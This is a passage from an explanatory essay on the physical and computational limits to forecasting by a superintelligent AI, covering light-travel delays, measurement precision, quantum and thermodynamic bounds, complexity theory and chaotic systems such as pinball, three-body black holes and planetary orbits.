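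The missing data usually matter very little because most things that could spoil a forecast move far more slowly than light. An asteroid approaching at 20 kilometres a second is about 1.7 million kilometres away a day before impact, and light crosses that distance in six seconds. Someone forecasting the next day could therefore already have seen it. If nobody has, it is too dark or something is blocking the view, and better telescopes might help. Anselmi describes a body that would stay outside the predictor's past light cone until after the forecast, but it must have travelled at very nearly the speed of light throughout the distant past.

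Distant objects also tend to have weak or steady effects, so old information about them is nearly as useful as current information. To forecast an eclipse a hundred years ahead with certainty, astronomers would need to know the present state of everything within a hundred light-years, including thousands of stars, but in practice they can safely ignore nearly all of it. In a chaotic system, however, even a tiny influence from far away can eventually change the outcome.

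The gap is even smaller for forecasts of human affairs. Light could travel between any two points on Earth's surface in at most 67 milliseconds, so only events on Earth from the last fraction of a second are outside a predictor's past light cone. The predictor may not know what people did before that, but this would be because it was secret or unrecorded, not because of the speed of light.

A burst of radiation is the main exception, because it travels as fast as any warning could. Düztaş imagines someone who releases a particle in a gravitational field and uses a perfect theory to predict its path. Gamma rays that left a distant galaxy long ago then arrive and knock the particle off course. No instrument at the predictor's location could have detected them at the time of the forecast. Solar flares are a less exotic example. A flare's X-rays arrive at the same time as its visible light, but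 the cloud of charged gas that sometimes follows takes many hours, so observers can see it coming.

A predictor may still be able to estimate the chance of a burst by watching its source beforehand. The Sun's surface often shows signs of activity before a flare, and a superintelligence might interpret them much better than people do. But it would have the same past light cone as a person standing next to it, so if the source had given no sign, both could only go by how often such bursts happen.

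### Delay inside the predictor

An AGI would also take up space, so signals would need time to travel between its parts. If it takes time *d* to combine its data and calculate, its forecast uses data at least that old. The unseen shell around the predicted event then grows from *cT* to *c*(*T* + *d*).

Anders Sandberg has studied how such delays would affect very large computers. His post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares the time a signal takes to cross a computer with the time of one processing step, which is about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) in a microprocessor. The table uses a one-nanosecond step throughout. Its figures for the chip and the planet-sized computer come from that post, and its figure for the solar swarm comes from Sandberg's earlier paper, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999).

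| Signal path | One-way time | Nanosecond steps in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip | 0.3 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| 300 metres of optical fibre in a data centre | 1.5 microseconds | 1,500 |
| Across a planet-sized computer, 12,000 km wide | 40 milliseconds | 40 million |
| Half the Earth's circumference, in vacuum | 67 milliseconds | 67 million |
| Between distant parts of a swarm of computers around the Sun | 660 seconds on average | 660 billion |

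Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in vacuum, so a signal would take about 100 milliseconds to travel through a cable halfway round the world. If one part of a computer has to request data from another and wait for the reply, the delay doubles.

If cooling and wiring are not a problem, doubling the radius of a spherical computer makes room for eight times as many components and only doubles the time a signal takes to cross it. But the components run as fast as before, so each completes twice as many steps while it waits for a signal from the far side. Sandberg's 1999 paper compares two imaginary designs. "Zeus", a ball of diamond-like material somewhat larger than the Earth, could store up to 10<sup>47</sup> bits, and a signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel from its centre to its surface. "Uranos", the swarm around the Sun, could store up to 100,000 times as much,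 but its signals take about 20,000 times as long.

The faster a mind thinks, the smaller it has to be to think as a unit. Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at human speed could span about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. By the same reasoning, a mind a million times faster could span only about 30 metres. A larger one would have to slow down or let its parts work separately for a while.

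Sandberg suggests dividing a large mind into a hierarchy, in which small modules react quickly to what is near them and higher levels combine their results more slowly. The human brain works somewhat like this, since much of perception and movement happens before a person is conscious of it. The drawback is that the machine has no single, up-to-date picture of the world. Modules in Tokyo and Buenos Aires have different past light cones, so for a moment they could make different but reasonable forecasts of the same event.

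The time data takes to travel matters more when the predicted events happen quickly. An AI spread around the world would lose almost nothing by waiting a tenth of a second for all its data before forecasting next week's weather. To forecast prices in a market where rivals trade within microseconds, it would have to rely on the module nearest the exchange, which would not yet have the latest data from everywhere else.

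## Why precise measurement and computation take time

A predictor that gets its data from the next room hardly has to wait for light, but it still has to measure and calculate. Finer measurement and longer computation generally take more time, and the argument from physical limits starts from this premise. Several separate relations, rather than a single law, connect precision with speed. An extra digit can require anything from a few more steps to more computation than any machine could carry out. Some limits on precision have nothing to do with time.

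### Averaging repeated measurements

Suppose that an instrument's readings scatter randomly around the true value with a standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread. If someone averages *N* independent readings, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is

σ/√*N*.

The variances of independent readings add. If each reading has a standard deviation of σ, the sum of *N* readings has a variance of *N*σ², so their average has a variance of σ²/*N* and a standard deviation of σ/√*N*. Making the error ten times smaller, which adds one decimal digit of precision, therefore requires a hundred times as many readings.

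For example, Bartoš and colleagues collected 350,757 coin flips, enough to estimate the chance of a coin landing on its starting face to within about 0.08 percentage points and so distinguish 50.8% from 50%. One more digit of precision would have needed about 35 million flips from their 48 volunteers.

In the formula, precision depends on the number of readings, not the time they take. A hundred thermometers can take a hundred readings at once, so a predictor with enough instruments doesn't always have to wait longer for a more precise result. But the errors in the readings have to be independent. If the factory set every thermometer half a degree too high, the average will be half a degree too high however many there are. Some quantities also change before anyone can measure them again.

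### Choosing between two possibilities

A predictor that only needs to know which of two things is true can often find out with far fewer observations. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to make such a choice with as few observations as possible on average. The observer weighs the evidence after each observation and stops once it is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance.

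For each observation *x*, the observer adds ln[*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)] to a running total, where *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₀(*x*) are the probabilities of seeing *x* under the two hypotheses. The test ends when the total passes an upper or a lower threshold. If each kind of mistake has the same probability ε, the expected number of observations is approximately

(1 − 2ε) ln[(1 − ε)/ε] / *D*,

where *D* is the average amount by which one observation moves the total towards the correct threshold. Cutting ε from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies this number by only 2.04.

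Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and someone tosses it to find out which. The strength of the evidence depends only on how far one side is ahead of the other. If they stop as soon as either side leads by 12, they will be wrong less than once in 100 times and will need 59 tosses on average. Being wrong less than once in 10,000 times requires a lead of 23, which takes 115 tosses on average.

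No finite number of tosses reduces the error to zero, because either coin could produce any sequence of heads and tails. As ε approaches zero, the logarithm in the formula grows without limit, and so does the number of tosses needed. The exception is a hypothesis that rules out an outcome completely. For example, a single tail proves that a coin does not have two heads.

Wald's test also needs many observations when the two possibilities are close together, because *D* shrinks with the square of the gap between them. Telling a coin that lands on its starting face 50.8% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time, with one mistake in 100, takes about 35,000 tosses on average. A gap ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many, as with averaging. Finding the exact load at which a bridge would collapse may therefore take many more measurements than finding out whether it can carry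 a particular lorry.

### Quantum limits on measurement

Giovannetti, Lloyd and Maccone, in *Quantum-Enhanced Measurements*, separate the limits that no method can beat from those that only reflect a poor choice of method. No method can beat Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. If Δ*x* is the spread in a particle's position and Δ*p* is the spread in its momentum, then

Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ is about 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the spread in speed is at least about 600 kilometres a second. For a tossed coin whose position someone knows to within a nanometre, it need be only about 10<sup>−23</sup> metres a second, which is far too little to affect the toss. The formula doesn't include the duration of the measurement, so measuring more slowly would not help. Experimenters can prepare "squeezed" states with a smaller spread in position,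 but only by accepting a larger one in momentum.

A similar relation between energy and time limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy has a spread of Δ*E* needs a time of at least πħ/(2Δ*E*) to reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell from its present one. People often take the relation to mean that measuring an energy to within Δ*E* requires a time of about ħ/Δ*E*. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls this a fallacy, which the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted.

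Better methods can beat what physicists call the standard quantum limit. An interferometer splits a beam of light in two, sends the halves along different paths and recombines them. The share of photons leaving by each exit shows how far one light wave has fallen behind the other, which reveals tiny differences between the paths. If the *N* photons are independent, each is like a coin toss, and the error shrinks only as 1/√*N*. If they are entangled, meaning that they share a quantum state with correlations that no classical light could have, the error can shrink as 1/*N*. With a million photons, the error could be around a millionth of a radian instead of a thousandth. This 1/*N* scaling is called the Heisenberg limit, and it appears to be a true limit of quantum mechanics. The standard quantum limit has no single agreed definition, but *Quantum enhanced measurements without entanglement*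 (2017) suggests using the term for the best that purely classical resources can achieve.

An experimenter can sometimes reach the same precision in less time by using more particles. Giovannetti and colleagues describe how to measure the frequency at which ions switch between two states. If *N* ions evolve undisturbed for a time *t*, the error in the frequency is 1/(*t*√*N*) for independent ions and 1/(*tN*) for entangled ones. To make the measurement ten times as precise, the experimenter could let the ions evolve for ten times as long or use a hundred times as many independent ions. If the ions are entangled, ten times as many would be enough, but noise easily destroys entanglement, so the full gain is hard to achieve.

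### How precise a clock can be

Clocks have a trade-off between precision and speed. For example, a clock could count the clicks of a Geiger counter next to a radioactive source, which come at random but average 1,000 a second. If the clock ticks at every click, it is fast but very irregular. If it ticks once every 100 clicks, it ticks only ten times a second, but much of the randomness averages out, and it runs for about 100 ticks before it is off by one tick.

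*Quantum Time Crystal Clock and its Performance* (2025) gives the general rule for such clocks. With Γ clicks a second and *M* clicks per tick, the accuracy is *M* and the tick rate is Γ/*M*, so their product is always Γ. *Fundamental accuracy-resolution trade-off for timekeeping devices* (2023) proves that all clocks based on memoryless random events face a trade-off between accuracy and tick rate. Quantum clocks may not follow the simple rule, but according to *Optimal time estimation and the clock uncertainty relation for stochastic processes* (2024), the accuracy of any clock can grow at most with the square of the time between ticks.

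Physicists also thought that a more precise clock had to give off much more heat. Erker, Mitchison and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous quantum clocks*, analysed a tiny clock driven by heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one, and found a trade-off between its waste heat and its performance. For clocks that lose energy at every stage, the limit is

*A* ≤ Σ/2,

where *A* is the number of ticks before the clock is off by one. Σ is the entropy it produces per tick, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and a clock produces it by giving off heat. A clock that stays accurate for a million ticks would have to produce at least two million units per tick.

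*Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics* (Meier, Minoguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a clock that avoids this limit. A single packet of energy travels around a ring of quantum systems, and the clock ticks when the packet jumps from the last site to the first. Only this jump produces entropy, because the packet moves along the rest of the ring without loss. Lengthening the ring makes the ticks more regular and adds hardly any heat. In simulations, accuracy grew roughly as *n*<sup>1.31</sup> for a ring of *n* sites, while the entropy per tick had to grow only as 4 ln *n*. If the same pattern held for much larger rings, and constant factors made little difference, an accuracy of a million ticks would need about 42 units of entropy per tick instead of two million.

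Nobody has yet built such a clock. In a real ring, the packet would sometimes escape, which would limit the ring's useful length, but Meier and colleagues regard this problem as technical rather than fundamental. The clock modelled in *A Quantum Mechanical Pendulum Clock* (2025) also beats the older limit, but only up to a point, after which giving off more heat no longer makes it more accurate.

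Reading a clock can produce far more entropy than running it. *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock* (Wadhia, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes a clock made from single electric charges hopping between two tiny traps, at 0.18 degrees above absolute zero. The hopping produced about 60 units of entropy per tick, while the sensor that recorded it produced between a billion and a hundred billion. When the experimenters reduced the sensor's power too far, noise hid the signal and the clock stopped working. Most of the heat therefore came from making a lasting record, and a predictor must also make lasting records of its measurements.

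### The energy cost of memory and prediction

Erasing one bit of memory gives off at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this bound in 1961. At room temperature the bound is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one watt of power is in principle enough to erase more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits a second.

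Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, although John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must use at least this much energy. Lloyd recounts that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation with reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum energy use. Even a reversible computer would have to use energy to remove its errors.

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, found a link between wasted energy and forecasting. They considered any system that responds to a changing signal from its surroundings, such as a molecule or a nerve cell. Its state contains some information about the signal's present value, which they call its memory. Part of this information also helps to predict the signal's next value, and they call the useless remainder "nostalgia". The average energy wasted when the signal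 changes is

*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* (*I*<sub>mem</sub> − *I*<sub>pred</sub>),

where *I*<sub>mem</sub> is the memory and *I*<sub>pred</sub> is the predictive part. Both are in natural units, in which one bit equals ln 2.

For example, suppose the wind blows from the north or the south, equally often overall, and a device always stores the wind's current direction. If the direction is completely random from one hour to the next, the stored bit does not help predict the next direction, and the device wastes *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 every hour. If the wind keeps its direction from one hour to the next 90% of the time, about 0.53 of the bit is predictive, so the waste falls to 47% of that amount.

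A device with a given amount of memory therefore wastes less energy if its memory is better at predicting the future. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found in simple models that nostalgia accounts for all the waste when the signal changes very slowly, but that there are other losses when it changes faster. The formula of Still and colleagues assumes that the device does not affect the signal, so it would not cover a forecaster whose announcements change what people do.

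### How fast matter can compute

Energy also limits the speed of a computer, even one that wastes none of it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system needs a time of at least

*h*/(4*E*)

to change into a state that a measurement could tell from the old one with certainty. Here *h* is Planck's constant, and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. In a long sequence of different states, each change takes at least about twice as long. One extra joule can therefore add at most about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations a second to a computer's speed. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only special states can reach the limit exactly.

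Lloyd applied this theorem in 2000 to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*² gives it an energy of 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, enough for 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Adding processors would not raise the total, because each would have a smaller share of the energy and run more slowly. To use all its energy and memory, the computer would have to become a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

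A kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for stricter limits on Lloyd's plasma computer, by a factor of a thousand for parallel calculations and a billion for serial ones, but still allows about 10<sup>39</sup> operations a second for ordinary matter. A present-day AI chip on a card weighing a kilogram or two does on the order of 10<sup>16</sup> simple arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of these counts as a thousand logical operations, the limit of 10<sup>39</sup> is around 10<sup>20</sup> times higher.

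Getting data in and out could then become the bottleneck. Lloyd considers a computer that stores 10<sup>23</sup> bits on individual atoms. At 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second, reading its entire memory once would take thousands of years.

### Calculating a band gap

Some calculations grow so quickly that even Lloyd's computer could not do them by brute force. One example is calculating the band gap of a material, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap helps determine the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. In principle, physicists can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation must treat them all together. The solution, called a wavefunction, has a separate value for every possible arrangement of the electrons.

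A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid with only 10 points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the 28 electrons have 1,000<sup>28</sup>, or 10<sup>84</sup>, possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Lloyd's plasma computer would need about 2 × 10<sup>33</sup> seconds to go through every arrangement once, and the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

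Physicists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space and estimates the effect of their repulsion. In a simple version, the local density approximation, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, treats the interactions between electrons in more detail, and its computing time grows roughly with the fourth power. The table compares the two methods, assuming that the simple one takes one minute for 100 electrons and that they differ only in how their computing time grows.

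| Electrons | Local density approximation | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The extra time makes the result more accurate, but not exact. The simple method often gives less than half the true band gap. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, an advanced version of GW did much better but was still wrong by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

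These requirements depend on the method. A quantum computer could hold all 10<sup>84</sup> values of the salt wavefunction in about 280 quantum bits, although finding the right wavefunction might still be difficult. Researchers could instead measure the band gap by shining light on a sample. Measurement might be necessary, because a real sample contains impurities that even an exact calculation for a perfect crystal would leave out.

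### Shortcuts that may or may not exist

A forecast can be impossible because the data do not exist or because nobody could do the calculation in time. We can usually be more certain of the first reason. If two possible states of the world would give a predictor exactly the same data, it must make the same forecast in both. If the outcomes differ, that forecast will be wrong in at least one state, however intelligent the predictor is. For the second reason, people who say that a calculation has no shortcut often mean only that nobody has found one.

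The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used assumption of this sort. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method must take at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> time, for some constant *c* above zero. Each extra variable would then multiply the time by a fixed factor. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on this hypothesis or a stronger version of it.

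In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger version, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove it soon. In October 2026 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the original hypothesis, and the stronger version fell with it. Fortnow described the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes a time of

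2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>,

where *O* stands for an unspecified constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than *cn* for any constant *c*, which is what the hypothesis had ruled out.

The practical gain is tiny. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 1.05*n* for a thousand variables and still 0.84*n* for a trillion. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the 3-SAT solvers already in use. The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through *n* cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The best methods for it still take roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

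The three researchers most associated with the hypothesis discussed its refutation in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, felt vindicated and thought much more efficient ways of computing might now be possible in many settings. Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately. The problems that seemed hard because of the hypothesis may still be hard, but researchers now need other reasons to think so.

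The more famous question of P versus NP, which is still open, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Fortnow believes that no quick method exists but sees no good approach to proving it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* points out that researchers have not even ruled out solving such logic puzzles in time that grows only with the square of their size.

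Finding out whether a method can be quick in every case might make little practical difference. A method that counts as quick in theory could still be too slow to use, for example if its running time grew with the hundredth power of the problem's size. If no method is quick in every case, existing software may still handle the cases that people care about.

Some proofs that a problem is hard rely on no unproved assumption. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case, and other mathematicians have proved that perfect play in a version of chess for boards of any size takes exponential time. But nobody has a comparable proof for most of the calculations a forecaster would want to do.

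### Methods that are faster and more accurate

A better method can improve speed and precision together. The series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) approaches π so slowly that ten correct decimals take more than ten billion terms. In 1706 John Machin found that π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239). Expanding this formula as a series gives ten decimals in fewer than ten terms.

A better choice of measurements can have a similar effect. Suppose someone wants the average temperature of a metal rod, and the temperature varies smoothly along it. With readings at *N* random points, the error shrinks as 1/√*N*. With accurate readings at evenly spaced points, a standard formula called Simpson's rule gives an error that shrinks as 1/*N*⁴, so ten times the precision takes about 1.8 times as many readings instead of a hundred times. The rule works so well because it uses the fact that nearby points have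 similar temperatures. If the thermometer gives noisy readings, however, the error from that noise still shrinks only as 1/√*N*.

AI can also improve both at once, as some fast weather models have done, but only while the data contain information that earlier methods did not use. Wadhia and colleagues made their clock about ten times more precise without taking new measurements. They had first counted how many charges passed all the way through the device, but then counted every hop, weighting it by the average time a charge takes to make that hop. This worked even when as many charges went backwards as forwards and the original count stayed near zero. These weights are already the best possible for an estimate that adds up hops, so a superintelligence using the same kind of estimate could not make it more precise without recording more hops.

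## How fast small errors grow

Even a huge improvement in measurement makes a forecast of a chaotic system last only a little longer. Errors grow exponentially, so each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by roughly the same amount of time.

### The horizon formula

Suppose that a predictor's measurement of a system is off by a small amount δ₀. If λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow, then after a time *t* the error is

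δ₀*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>.

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ. The time at which this happens is the prediction horizon *T*, so δ₀*e*<sup>λ*T*</sup> = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ.

Physicists call 1/λ the Lyapunov time. In that time, an error grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

Measuring a million times more precisely divides the initial error δ₀ by a million. Because ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, this adds about 13.8 Lyapunov times to the horizon, however precise the original measurement was. Heninger and Johnson describe such gains in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* as logarithmic returns. If a predictor's initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance, it would have to reduce the error to a millionth of the tolerance to double its horizon, and to a trillionth to double it again.

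Better measurement extends a forecast far more in a system that isn't chaotic. Because errors in a coin toss grow only in proportion to time, someone who measured the spin a million times more precisely could predict a toss that lasted a million times as long. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) describes a chaotic example that Dean Foster used in a statistics class, an ideal billiard table on which each collision multiplies an angular error by ten. Even if the initial error were only 10<sup>−100</sup>, it would ruin the forecast after about a hundred collisions.

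The formula is a simplification. The exponent λ is a long-run average, and real errors often grow in bursts, for example when two balls collide. Errors also stop growing once they are as large as the system itself. And if small errors grow faster than large ones, as Edward Lorenz argued for the weather, better measurement extends the forecast by even less time than the formula gives.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

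In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger used a simplified game of pinball to show how short a prediction horizon can be. Three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The board is level and has no friction, and the ball bounces off the discs without losing speed. Nobody touches it after the launch. The error grows like this:

1. The ball approaches a disc slightly to one side of its predicted path, by a distance *d*. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits it at a point where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*.
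2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is off by twice that amount, or at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. The ball then travels at least a distance *L* to the next disc, by which time it is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*. With these measurements, that is 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the initial error is 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the next disc in the centre might miss it.

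Heninger started with an atom's width because he thought the uncertainty principle made it impossible to place the ball more precisely. That would be roughly right for an electron, but a pinball weighs about 80 grams. When an object of mass *m* moves freely for a time *t*, the uncertainty principle normally blurs its final position by at least about

√(ħ*t*/*m*).

A ball moving at one metre a second crosses the gap in a twentieth of a second, which gives a blur of about 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Ten million is about 5<sup>10</sup>, so starting from this blur instead of one the size of an atom adds only ten bounces, for a total of 22.

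Heat brings the limit back up towards the size of an atom. At room temperature, an 80-gram ball has a random speed of about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres a second, so it drifts about a tenth of an atom's width between discs. A predictor could measure this drift or cool the machine, but air and the board would keep disturbing the ball. Even the best polish also leaves bumps an atom high on the discs, and a bump can change the direction of the bounce. In principle the predictor could map every bump in advance, but it would have to keep updating the map because collisions wear the surface. Heat and roughness therefore make an atom's width a reasonable limit for an ordinary pinball machine, though Heninger gave a different reason for it.

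The size of the initial error matters little, as the table shows. The last row starts with an error of one Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect their present theories of space and gravity to fail, and nobody could measure a pinball's position that precisely.

| Initial error | What it corresponds to | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | The width of a hair | 4 |
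| 10<sup>−10</sup> metres | The width of an atom | 12 |
| 10<sup>−11</sup> metres | The ball's thermal drift between discs | 14 |
| 10<sup>−17</sup> metres | The quantum blur of an 80-gram ball | 22 |
| 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres | The Planck length | 48 |

These numbers are for a ball with no width, as in Heninger's calculation. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm wide, so its centre travels a shorter distance between collisions. The error would therefore grow about threefold with each bounce instead of fivefold, which would make every horizon in the table nearly 50% longer. Describing the ball as a quantum wave would not help, because the wave spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error and gives only probabilities for where the ball will be. The exact limit is uncertain, but no superintelligence could predict a hundred bounces.

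### A gas and a distant electron

An error can also come from something the predictor left out. The physicist Michael Berry imagined a box of gas whose molecules behave like billiard balls, and asked how soon the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would change their paths. According to *The Structure of Opacity*, Berry's answer was about 50 collisions. Hammett, citing an exercise in a textbook by T. Padmanabhan, gives about 60 for air at room temperature and pressure.

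The electron's pull is extremely weak, but the error it causes grows much faster than in pinball. A molecule in air travels about two hundred times its own width between collisions, so by the same geometry each collision multiplies an error by several hundred. If the factor is 300, 50 collisions, which take about a hundred-millionth of a second in air, multiply the error by about 10<sup>124</sup>.

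Berry also considered billiards, where the gravity of people standing near the table would make the motion of ideal balls uncertain after six or seven collisions. Unlike an astronomer forecasting an eclipse, a predictor following every molecule of a gas would have to allow for almost everything in its past light cone.

The electron matters only in an imaginary gas that obeys Newton's laws exactly. In real air, the quantum uncertainty in a molecule's position grows to about the width of the molecule by its next collision. So even a predictor that knew about every electron in the universe could not follow individual molecules for more than a collision or two.

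### Three black holes

Gravity can produce chaos with only three objects. When three bodies of similar mass orbit one another, they usually move irregularly until one escapes and leaves the other two orbiting each other. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, studied how precisely a computer must calculate to follow this motion.

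Boekholt and colleagues simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses that started at rest. When one body had escaped, they reversed all the velocities and ran the simulation back to the beginning. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate simulation should return to where it started. If it doesn't, rounding errors have grown so much that the simulation no longer follows the true path. At roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the simulations failed this test. The researchers then repeated it with smaller and smaller errors, down to 10<sup>−70</sup>. By their formula, about ten more decimal digits of precision are needed to halve the share of failures.

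Boekholt and colleagues applied the result to triples of black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light-years) from the others. A parsec is about 10<sup>51</sup> Planck lengths. Even with a precision of one Planck length, up to 5% of the triples would still fail, so they call those triples fundamentally unpredictable.

None of these triples had any overall rotation. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (Boekholt and Portegies Zwart, 2023) reports that the unpredictable share rose to about 30% for rotating triples, partly because they stay together longer, which gives errors more time to grow. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart had expected rotating triples to be less chaotic, because the bodies would pass one another at greater distances. For triples of dust grains, the unpredictable share was about 50%, since an error the size of the Planck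 length has to grow less to reach the size of a smaller system.

The conclusion does not depend on the Planck length being the smallest meaningful distance, which is uncertain. A black hole of this mass takes about 42,000 years to cross the triple. Over that time, the formula for quantum blur gives about 10<sup>−29</sup> metres, or several hundred thousand Planck lengths.

Ignoring stars elsewhere in the galaxy causes a much larger error. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart estimate that a star like the Sun, a thousand parsecs away, would shift the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres. That shift would have to grow by a factor of only 10<sup>15</sup> to become as large as the triple. Between 49% and 77% of such triples, depending on their rotation, would magnify it that much within the age of the universe. A predictor that left out one such star would usually fail long before quantum effects mattered.

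Even so, these horizons are very long by human standards. An error typically takes about as long to grow by a factor of *e* as a black hole takes to cross the triple. An error the size of the Planck length would therefore take several million years to grow as large as the triple.

### The planets

The planets' motion is also chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is so long that people have used it as the model of a predictable system. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, puts that time at about five million years for Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. Chaos therefore makes an error only about 0.02% larger over a thousand years.

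An error in the Earth's predicted position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. If astronomers were wrong by 15 metres about where the Earth is today, their forecast would be off by about 150 metres after 10 million years and by 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. Reducing the initial error to 15 micrometres would delay an error that large by only about 60 million years.

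To see further ahead, astronomers simulate many possible futures and count the outcomes. In 2009 Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, roughly the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant. The simulations started from slightly different conditions, all consistent with observations. A single simulation took nearly four months, according to Paris Observatory's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009). In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun.

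In one simulation, the orbits of all four inner planets became unstable after more than three billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 slightly different versions of what followed. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus did in 18 and Mercury did in one. In five others, Mars left the solar system. Small differences in the planets' positions could therefore lead to very different outcomes.

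*Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) raises doubts about the collisions with the Earth in earlier simulations. It reports 1,600 simulations, and the Earth's orbit remained stable in all of them. It suggests that the earlier simulations may not have followed Mercury's closest approaches accurately enough once its orbit was very elongated.

The earlier simulations also left out passing stars. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, found that passing stars raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by about 50 to 80%. They estimated a chance of about 0.2% that the Earth will collide with another planet or leave the solar system. In their simulations, the planets' starting positions differed by at most 2 cm, far less than the real uncertainty. Astronomers who knew every planet's position to within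 a few centimetres would therefore still not know which of these futures to expect.

### What chaos leaves predictable

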